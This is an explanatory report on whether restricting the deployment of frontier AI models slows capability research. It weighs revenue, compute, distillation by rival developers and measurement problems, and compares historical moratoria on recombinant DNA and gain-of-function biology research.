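# Does restricting the deployment of AI models slow frontier capability development?

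## What counts as restricting deployment, and what would count as slowing the frontier?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. In late 2026, the leading publicly available models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which topped the capability index of the research group Epoch AI when Hong (2026) tested them in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* After finishing a frontier model, a company tests it, adjusts it and uses it internally before offering it to customers. Sometimes a company or a government deliberately lengthens this delay, as happened in 2026, often because it fears what outsiders might do with the model.

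Supporters of these holds may also hope that releasing each model later gives everyone more time to prepare for stronger ones. Whether it does depends on what the company does during the hold. If its research needs the money and users that a release brings, a hold could delay the next model. But if its researchers keep working with the finished model, the hold delays customers' access without slowing the research.

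### From training run to product

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

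The company's own staff are usually the first users. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, with AI research among the most valuable uses, and thought that some systems might never be released outside them. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that charts Anthropic published in December 2026 included three internal models, from August, September and November, that the public could not use, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2.

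A limited release to a few outsiders, such as testers, government bodies or chosen customers, may come next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 at about this point. METR (2026) dated its observations 23 September and published its summary on 9 November, nearly seven weeks later. It worked from an early snapshot of the model, so the stages can overlap. Public release then opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can recall those once others have copied them.

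### Where a restriction can take effect

Restrictions can enter this process at several points, and most of them come well before a customer sees anything.

| Point | What the restriction limits | Example | Does it restrict deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chips, electricity, data | A ban on selling advanced chips to a country | No |
| Funding | Money for the work | A government stops grants for a line of research | No |
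| Research | The work itself | A moratorium, or a pause in training stronger models | No |
| Publication | What other researchers can learn | A developer keeps its methods secret | No |
| Release | Who outside the company can use the model | A release hold, or access for selected organisations only | Yes |
| Sale abroad | Which countries' customers can use the model | A licence requirement for foreign customers | Yes, for those customers |

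A ban on chip exports limits the chipmaker's sales, but it belongs with limits on inputs because it leaves AI developers in the targeted country short of compute, the processing power they need for training, experiments and customer service. Limits on inputs can also fail to cover models that advance the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, as 机器之心 reported. A cap on training runs at that number would not have affected those models.

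Pachocki's essay proposes a limit on development, not release. Developers would commit to staying below a measured limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go further (passage quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Whether a company kept to the limit would not depend on how many models it released.

Laws differ on whether "deployment" includes a company's internal use of a model. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions expressly include internal use. A statute with such a definition might apply to the company's own researchers, and it would then restrict research as well as sales. To test whether restricting deployment slows research,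 "deployment" has to mean only use by people outside the company, with internal use treated separately.

### Four things that might slow down

"Slowing AI" is just as ambiguous. It can mean slowing the leader's internal frontier (the best model any developer has working internally), the public frontier (the best model customers can use), or the followers, the developers behind the leader who can learn from its released models and published results. People also sometimes treat a change in the internal-public gap, the distance between a developer's best internal model and the best public one, as if it were a change in the speed of research.

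An illustrative example, with invented numbers, separates them. Suppose that one developer leads the field, gains one unit of capability a month and finishes a new model every month. It releases each model two months after finishing it. In month 12 its staff therefore have a model at level 12 and the public has one at level 10. From then on, a rule requires a wait of six months. Suppose also that research continues exactly as before. (This is the assumption that real cases have to test.)

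| Month | Internal frontier | Public frontier without the rule | Public frontier with the rule | Gap with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| 17 | 17 | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| 18 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| 24 | 24 | 22 | 18 | 6 |

The public gets each new model four months later than it otherwise would, and the gap between public models and the internal frontier grows from two units to six. The internal frontier still reaches every level on the same date as before, so the rule has not slowed frontier development.

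An outside observer could easily misread this. Someone who watched only public models between months 12 and 16 would see progress stop. Someone who started watching in month 16 would see a gain of one unit a month, the same as before the rule, and might conclude that the rule had made no difference.

The gap is also a poor guide to the speed of research, because it can widen whether research speeds up or slows down. When progress is steady, the gap in units equals the monthly gain multiplied by the lag in months. A developer that tripled its pace and kept the two-month lag would have a gap of six units without any rule. If the six-month rule instead slowed research, cutting the monthly gain to 0.9 units, the internal frontier would stand at 22.8 units by month 24 instead of 24, but the gap would settle at 5.4 units, up from the original two. The gap still matters for its own sake, since a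 wide one leaves outsiders unprepared for what the developers already have.

In this example, followers that learn mainly from the leader's released models could also lose up to four months. Followers that rely on their own research might lose no time, and they would then get closer to the public frontier while staying just as far behind the leader's internal models.

### How to measure capability

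Capability has no natural unit, and the closest substitute is probably Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, a statistical model that places the capabilities of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale, so good results on hard benchmarks count for more. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

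The index gives a rough estimate of how far followers are behind leaders. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, at 135 and o1, from December, at 142. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, scored 139 in January 2025. On these estimates, a follower passed o1-preview's level about four months after its release, although the margins of error overlap. The data also include unreleased models, which are not necessarily ahead of public ones. For example, Google's PaLM, from April 2022, scored 115, slightly below the 119 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from the month before.

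A known weakness of benchmarks is that developers can tune models to do well on them. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

METR uses a different measure, the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. A stricter version uses an 80% success rate. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

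Hours and minutes are easier to picture than index points, but equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A sudden change in the doubling time may reflect the tasks more than the pace of research. METR's own researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

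Pretraining loss, the third measure, shows how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training stage, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same quantity. A developer can compute it for a model nobody outside has seen, but it has a serious weakness, which is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that pretraining strength at OpenAI hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though few users would say the models didn't improve in that time. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared between companies, not the raw numbers,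 as oaoage notes.

The internal frontier matters most for the question, but it is the hardest of the four outcomes to observe. METR's published time horizons cover public models. Epoch AI's trend data mostly uses release dates, so a hold would move the points on the chart even if nothing changed in the laboratory. Outsiders who get access cannot always publish what they learn. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to publish regular figures, including how it divides its compute. Such figures would help show whether a hold shifts resources towards research.

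### Slower than what?

Even a perfect measure of the internal frontier would not be enough to establish whether a restriction slowed research. That also requires knowing what would have happened without the restriction, which nobody can observe.

Extending the earlier trend and checking whether progress falls below it is an unreliable way to measure a restriction's effect when the trend itself keeps changing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Progress on three of the measures had sped up, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But several curves fitted each measure about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The choice of curve could therefore affect whether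 a later restriction appears to have slowed progress.

Comparing progress after a restriction with the earlier trend can hide the restriction's effect. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If a restriction had begun that month and halved the new rate, loss would still have fallen 3.5 times as fast as before, and an analyst who extrapolated the old trend would have reported an acceleration.

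Another approach is to compare the restricted developer with an unrestricted one, but the restriction can affect both. The unrestricted developer may gain some of the restricted developer's customers, or be unable to learn from models that developer would have released.

Random assignment would deal with much of this, and researchers can arrange it on a small scale. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in the full eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the assignment was random, the Opus 4.6 group's results are a fair estimate of how the Fable 5 group would have done without Fable 5.

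Governments do not impose release holds at random. The holds tend to fall on models that somebody already considers unusually capable, so the developers under a hold are likely to be the fast ones and may well outpace their rivals whether or not the hold slows them. History can offer a rougher comparison, based on a restriction with a known starting date, some record of the research before and after it, and, if possible, a similar field that was not restricted.

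## How does releasing a model feed the research behind the next one?

Releasing a model tends to speed up research on the next one. Customers bring in money, and the prospect of more customers attracts investors. Users show the developer where the model fails, and rivals respond with better models, which pushes the developer to move faster. But a release also takes chips and engineers away from research. Customer requests run on chips that could have run experiments, and the engineers who keep the product working aren't building the next model. Holding a model back reverses all of these effects, though not all at the same time.

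### Money from customers and investors

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. It puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, when Anthropic accounted for about $65 billion. The two companies' figures aren't quite comparable, because when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole payment while OpenAI counts only its own share.

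Developers vary widely in how much they depend on this money. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which uses audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Sales therefore covered about 38% of its costs, and investors paid for most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* reports that OpenAI also committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is more than OpenAI's annualised revenue in August.

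Anthropic came much closer to covering its costs with revenue. The amended prospectus for its November 2026 share sale reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter. The company still made a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The investment research firm Sacra puts revenue for the first nine months of the year at $33.2 billion and the operating loss at $1.3 billion, so sales covered about 96% of operating costs.

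Investors' money also depends on releases, so it probably doesn't follow that a hold would hurt Anthropic's research far more than OpenAI's. People who buy shares in a loss-making developer are paying for sales they expect later, and a hold that looked permanent would deter them as surely as it would deter customers.

Withholding one model also doesn't stop a developer from selling its others. Anthropic kept its strongest model, Claude Mythos, from the public throughout the second quarter of 2026, but its revenue still rose 144% that quarter. Nobody can tell how much more it would have earned by releasing Mythos, but withholding the model did not leave it short of money.

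### Chips and engineers

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). For 2025, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's split from press reports and took figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from the documents they published when they sold shares.

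| Developer and period | Revenue | Research compute | Compute for serving users | Research share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5bn | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3bn | Most of $8.9bn | Under a third of $8.9bn | Not stated exactly |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53m | $142m | $38m | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27m | $183m | $9m | 95% |

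Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative". Still, the pattern limits how much compute a company can free up for research by holding back a model. If Z.ai had stopped serving customers altogether, it would have gained only about 5% more research compute.

A developer could use any chips that did become free straight away, even if its next big training run weren't ready, by starting more experiments or giving its own researchers more AI help. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses the MiniMax and Z.ai documents to show that the run producing the finished model accounts for less than half of research compute. Much of the rest goes to experiments at various scales.

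The two uses compete because chips are scarce. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year in the spring of 2026. The number the world could serve was growing only three- to fourfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record spending.

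When chips are scarce, holding back a new model might free hardly any of them. If customers are already waiting to use the older models, the developer can run those on its servers instead. It would mainly lose the extra revenue from the new model's higher price. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic charged two and a half times as much per token for Fable 5.1 as for Opus 5.5, so this loss could be substantial even if the servers stayed just as busy.

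The staff that a hold on release would free for research are harder to count than the chips. Releasing a model takes engineers to run the service, build products around it, block misuse and help large customers. Some of them could move to research during a hold, but someone who is good at keeping a service online isn't necessarily good at designing experiments. Moving staff is therefore likely to help research less than moving chips, and more slowly.

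### What users and rivals add

Wide use gives a developer information that it can't easily produce itself. Customers try tasks the developer didn't think to test, and their complaints show which failures matter. If its terms of service allow, the developer can turn records of real work into new training tasks. It also learns what people will pay for and can direct research accordingly.

Internal use replaces some of this feedback. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and they can report problems in more detail than most customers would. But Sacra counts about 40 million smaller customers as well as the 11,900 that each spent at least $100,000 in a year. Staff at an AI company mostly write code and do AI research, so a developer that holds back a model probably loses little feedback on those tasks and much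 more on law, medicine or accounting. Feedback on coding and research may matter most for the speed of AI research. A limited release could provide some of the missing feedback.

AI developers compete partly by imitating each other's products. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with two of its own, one in April and one in May. OpenAI was no doubt working on coding already, but competitors learn from a successful product that something is possible and that customers want it. Many companies also buy from both developers and, according to Sacra, move work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task.

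This gives a developer a strong reason not to fall behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to disappointment with several of its models and to a strong model from OpenAI, though he also mentions customers' worries about data retention and a possible summer lull. Sales still grew 47% in three months. Even so, a developer whose release is on hold can expect to lose some customers to rivals, who then spend the money on research.

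The effect of a hold on rivals' effort is less clear. Rivals might relax, because the best model on the market is now easier to beat, or they might hurry to win customers while the leader can't respond. If they know that the leader has a stronger unreleased model, they have little reason to relax.

### What followers can take from a released model

Followers gain from a release without buying the developer's secrets. They can distil the released model, which means training their own model on its answers to many questions. This can spare them much of the trial and error that went into training the original. They can also use the released model in their research to write code, run experiments and analyse results. The speed-up METR measured with Fable 5 suggests that this could be useful, at least on some tasks.

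AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions both methods and argues that they make powerful AI arrive sooner and shrink the leader's lead. It describes this as plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing models, but concludes that the benefits are probably larger and argues against delaying release on its own. The post doesn't measure either effect or name any laboratory that has distilled a rival's model.

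Indirect evidence suggests that followers learn from released models, but it has another plausible explanation. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best model with downloadable weights on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability in October 2026, at a level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Such a short lag could mean that followers learn a lot from released models, or that they are good at research themselves. Z.ai's accounts show that it spends heavily on its own research. If the leader held back its new models for a long time, the effect on the lag would help to separate these explanations. If followers fell further behind the leader's internal models during that time, they had probably been relying on its releases.

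Dependence is easier to see when a developer publishes a model's weights. As Sacra notes, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model directly on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so it did not need to distil anything.

Distillation mainly helps followers approach the level of the model they copy, so it advances them more than it advances the internal frontier. It can still affect the frontier indirectly, by making the leader feel less secure. By contrast, a rival nearly level with the leader could overtake the leader by using its model to help with research.

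Anthropic has tried to keep the revenue from release while denying rivals this help. AI Futures Notes reports that the company has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. If such blocks worked well, withholding a model would do little more to slow followers, who would already get little help from the public version. But effective blocks are hard to design. A request to fix a training script looks much the same whether it comes from a student or a competing laboratory, and a rival can spread its questions over many accounts.

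Anthropic's record on enforcing its rules gives some idea of the difficulty. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. That covers every kind of violation, and distillation may be a small part of it, but customers who broke the rules were still able to buy a great deal before Anthropic caught them.

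### A worked example

The two largest effects on the developer itself are lost sales, which slow its research, and freed chips, which speed it up. Some invented numbers help to compare them. Suppose that research speed varies with the square root of research inputs, a simple way to represent diminishing returns. Doubling the inputs then raises speed by only about 41%.

Suppose sales fund 60% of the research budget and a hold on deployment removes 30% of sales. The budget falls by 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. If research speed varies with the square root of the budget, speed falls by about 9%, since √0.82 ≈ 0.91.

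The hold frees chips for research. Suppose half of all compute serves users, the other half goes to research, and the hold frees 30% of the half that serves users. Research then has 65 of every 100 chips instead of 50, a rise of 30%. Speed rises by a factor of √1.3, a gain of about 14%.

The results are sensitive to the assumptions, as the other rows below show.

| Assumption | Change in research inputs | Change in speed |
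|---|---|---|
| Sales fund 60% of research and fall 30% | −18% | −9% |
| The same, but investors replace half of the lost money | −9% | −5% |
| The same fall in sales, and investors also cut their share by 30% | −30% | −16% |
| Half of compute serves users, and the hold frees 30% of it | +30% | +14% |
| Only 30% of compute serves users, and the hold frees 30% of it | +13% | +6% |

The last row is closer to Anthropic's position in early 2026, and the gain there is less than half as large. The calculation also slightly overstates the benefit of the freed chips, because it treats compute as the only research input, and a smaller budget would leave less money for staff too. If compute made up half of research inputs, 30% more of it would raise speed by only about 7%. But compute does seem to be the main input. MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on its entire staff,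 and Z.ai about two and a half times.

### Why the gain can come first

A developer already has its chips, so it can quickly move them from customers to researchers. It has also promised to pay for many of them whether or not it uses them. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity in the original prospectus, of which 70% by value can't be cancelled. When sales fall, leaving these chips idle would be wasteful.

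Lost sales take longer to affect research. Anthropic ended September 2026 with $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, before its share sale. Losing 30% of its third-quarter revenue would have cost it about $5.1 billion, or 4% of that reserve, so it could have kept its research budget unchanged for several quarters. Research would suffer later, when the company had to decide how much new capacity to order or had to ask investors for more money.

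In the worked example, suppose that researchers have the freed chips for six months and lose them just as the smaller budget takes effect. The six faster months produce about 0.84 months of extra progress. After that, research loses about 0.09 months of progress every month, so the gain lasts roughly another nine months. A year after the hold began, the internal frontier would be slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but after two years it would be behind.

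This order isn't guaranteed. Compute rented at short notice made up about half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill, and it cost significantly more than compute under long contracts. A company worried about its sales might let those rentals lapse first. Research would then gain few chips, and the savings would help offset the lost revenue. A developer with little cash might have to cut research almost immediately.

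Investors' patience matters at least as much. If they treat the hold on release as a short delay, they can cover the lost revenue, and the research budget may not fall. If they take it as a sign that future models will be hard to sell, they may stop funding the developer before it has lost much revenue, because they act on what they expect.

Views on investors' patience differed in late 2026. In *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, Hoffman (2026) reported in October that lenders financing the boom were growing noticeably more fearful and exasperated. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) used Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. Both could be right, since a company with Anthropic's reserves can withstand caution among lenders that would stop a weaker borrower. Investors had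 also begun to distinguish between developers. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares.

### Would lost revenue slow the frontier?

Lost revenue could slow research by more than the 9% in the worked example, which compares a smaller budget with a constant one. But Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026). On the same square-root rule, a developer whose research inputs quadrupled in a year would double its research speed. If lost revenue kept those inputs flat instead, research would end the year at half the speed it would have reached. Real spending does not translate so neatly into research, but a developer could still fall far behind its own plans without shrinking.

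Investors can't easily fund that growth alone. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of compute and infrastructure commitments in its amended prospectus. About half of that falls due before 2031, an average of roughly $105 billion a year, while revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic is counting on much higher sales, and several years without new models to sell would make it hard to honour the contracts, let alone sign more.

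Sceptics can dispute several steps in this chain. Some developers don't depend on selling frontier models. Google, for example, can pay for AI research out of its other businesses, and it makes its own AI chips. Chips that one developer stops renting will probably go to someone else, perhaps a rival with a model almost as good. Most AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier developers, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues, so a frontier developer with enough money could outbid those users and keep growing even if the world's chip supply did not.

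A lasting fall in AI revenue would probably slow the growth of computing too. Axios put the largest cloud companies' 2026 capital spending at nearly $700 billion as they race to build AI capacity. This spending weakens an older reply, that computing gets cheaper for reasons unrelated to frontier AI, such as demand from video games.

Much of the disagreement depends on how long a restriction lasts and how many developers it covers. The sceptics have the better argument when a restriction delays one well-funded developer by a few months. That developer can cover the loss from its reserves and keep selling its older models, and its researchers may even gain chips. A ban on every developer's new models for several years would be more likely to slow research. No rival could pick up the lost sales, investors would have no obvious winner to move their money to, and research would probably shrink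 with the market, as it tends to in other industries. Even so, the slowdown might take a year or two to appear, and by then AI systems inside the laboratories could be doing much more of the research.

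## Did moratoria on biology research slow the research?

Biologists and governments have temporarily stopped biological research several times since the 1970s. These moratoria mostly restricted the research itself or its funding, not the use of its results. The best-measured moratorium slowed research, but the effect was strongest for about three years and weakest at leading universities. There is much less evidence about the others.

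### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues joined pieces of DNA in a test tube and got bacteria to copy the result. This technique, called recombinant DNA, lets researchers move genes between species. Some biologists feared that it could produce bacteria that carried cancer-causing genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Berg, Baltimore, Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments.

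The letter calling for the moratorium asked scientists to pause experiments involving animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Other recombinant DNA work could continue. The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

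The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar and agreed that most of the work could go ahead under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the same principle in June 1976. Researchers with NIH funding had to follow them, but companies could choose whether to. NIH did not propose a replacement until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

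An industry grew quickly under these rules. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and its scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978. US regulators approved the product in 1982. The scientists had built the insulin gene chemically instead of taking it from human cells, so they avoided the strictest containment rules. A rival team from Harvard that wanted to use human DNA had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, in England.

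This record shows that the moratorium did the field no lasting damage, but it doesn't rule out a temporary slowdown. A seven-month delay to two kinds of experiment would be hard to spot in the eight years between the letter and the approved drug, especially since the drug, insulin, depended on neither kind. There is also no similar field without a moratorium to compare it with. The guidelines may even have helped the industry, if they persuaded politicians not to pass harsher laws.

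### Bird flu, 2011 to 2013

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely spread between people. The teams sent their results to *Science* and *Nature*. In December a committee that advises the US government on biosecurity asked both journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

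In January 2012, while that dispute went on, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would not try to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals or experiment with the altered viruses they already had, but they could still study strains found in nature.

The 60-day pause became what Akst, in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, calls a year-long moratorium. The attempt to withhold the details failed much sooner. A World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication in February, the US committee changed its mind in March after reading revised versions, and both papers had appeared by the end of June. For the rest of 2012, anyone could read how to make the virus spread between ferrets, but the people best placed to take the next step had agreed not to, whereas a release hold restricts access to results while the research continues.

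The pause probably delayed follow-up experiments by about a year, and slightly longer in the United States, where researchers had to wait for new funding rules. It worked because few laboratories could do the experiments and the leading ones had agreed to it. But it did not deter the researchers, and in August 2013 Fouchier, Kawaoka and others announced plans for similar experiments on H7N9, a bird flu that had begun infecting people in China that year.

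### The US funding pause, 2014 to 2017

The U.S. Government (2014) announced the next pause on 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It would release no new money for certain gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. Officials asked everyone else doing such work to stop voluntarily, and expected to have a permanent policy in less than a year.

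NIH lifted the funding pause on gain-of-function research on 19 December 2017, more than three years after it began (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017).

Even for researchers with federal money, the stop was only partial. Work under federal contracts had stopped, but the pause was voluntary for scientists with existing grants (U.S. Government, 2014). Computer modelling, studies of isolated genes and most flu surveillance could continue. NIH at first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. By the end, its director, Francis Collins, put the number at 21, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Ten of those had later received money through case-by-case exemptions.

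The other 11 projects never got an exemption. Collins called them "probably obsolete", according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, and expected anyone who wanted to resume to reapply from the beginning. Other research may have answered their questions, or three years without money may have ended them. Either way, roughly half of the affected projects lost far more than the planned year.

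During the pause, Kawaoka's laboratory looked for mutations that help a bird-flu enzyme work in mammalian cells, using a method that involved no live virus. When the pause ended, he told CIDRAP that his team would propose testing those mutations in viruses (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). Because he could prepare for the banned step during the pause, he probably lost less than the full three years. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, described a less productive time, when colleagues' work was in limbo and researchers spent much of their time justifying it.

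There is little sign that the pause drove work abroad. It stopped some work there, putting on hold approved US-funded bird-flu experiments at Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands. The coronavirus research in Wuhan, China, is a more disputed example. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns on the subject, uses released emails to describe how an NIH committee decided that US-funded experiments there fell outside the pause. Some of the hybrid viruses later proved more harmful to mice carrying human genes. This suggests that the pause's definition of restricted research was too narrow, or that officials read it too narrowly. But the work continued in Wuhan because officials allowed it, not because it had moved there to escape the pause.

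The pause did not cover privately funded research, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a government tries to stop a whole field. In 2017, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued for extending the restrictions to private funding.

### The 2025 order and the ban that followed

A stricter US policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). In June, NIH (2025) ended its support for such projects in countries of concern or countries with weak oversight, and began suspending others.

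The new moratorium affected research well beyond the viruses covered in 2014. By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of the disease. An NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

The replacement was late again. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the policy, told Reason (2025) in September that he saw no practical reason for the White House to have missed its deadline. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026. It bans federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work seeks, or runs a substantial risk of, one of seven outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment, and the result could seriously harm society. Researchers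 who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The ban is still mainly a condition on federal funding. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. Officials only encourage institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, though refusing may count against them if they later apply for federal funding. Purely computational research is mostly exempt.

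Borderline projects can eventually go ahead if an independent panel finds that they fall outside the ban. NIH confirmed in its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the flagged projects stay suspended until that panel and detailed guidance exist. NIH gave agencies 120 days to write the guidance, although the policy allows 180, which would run into January 2027. Some researchers will therefore have waited about a year and a half for an answer.

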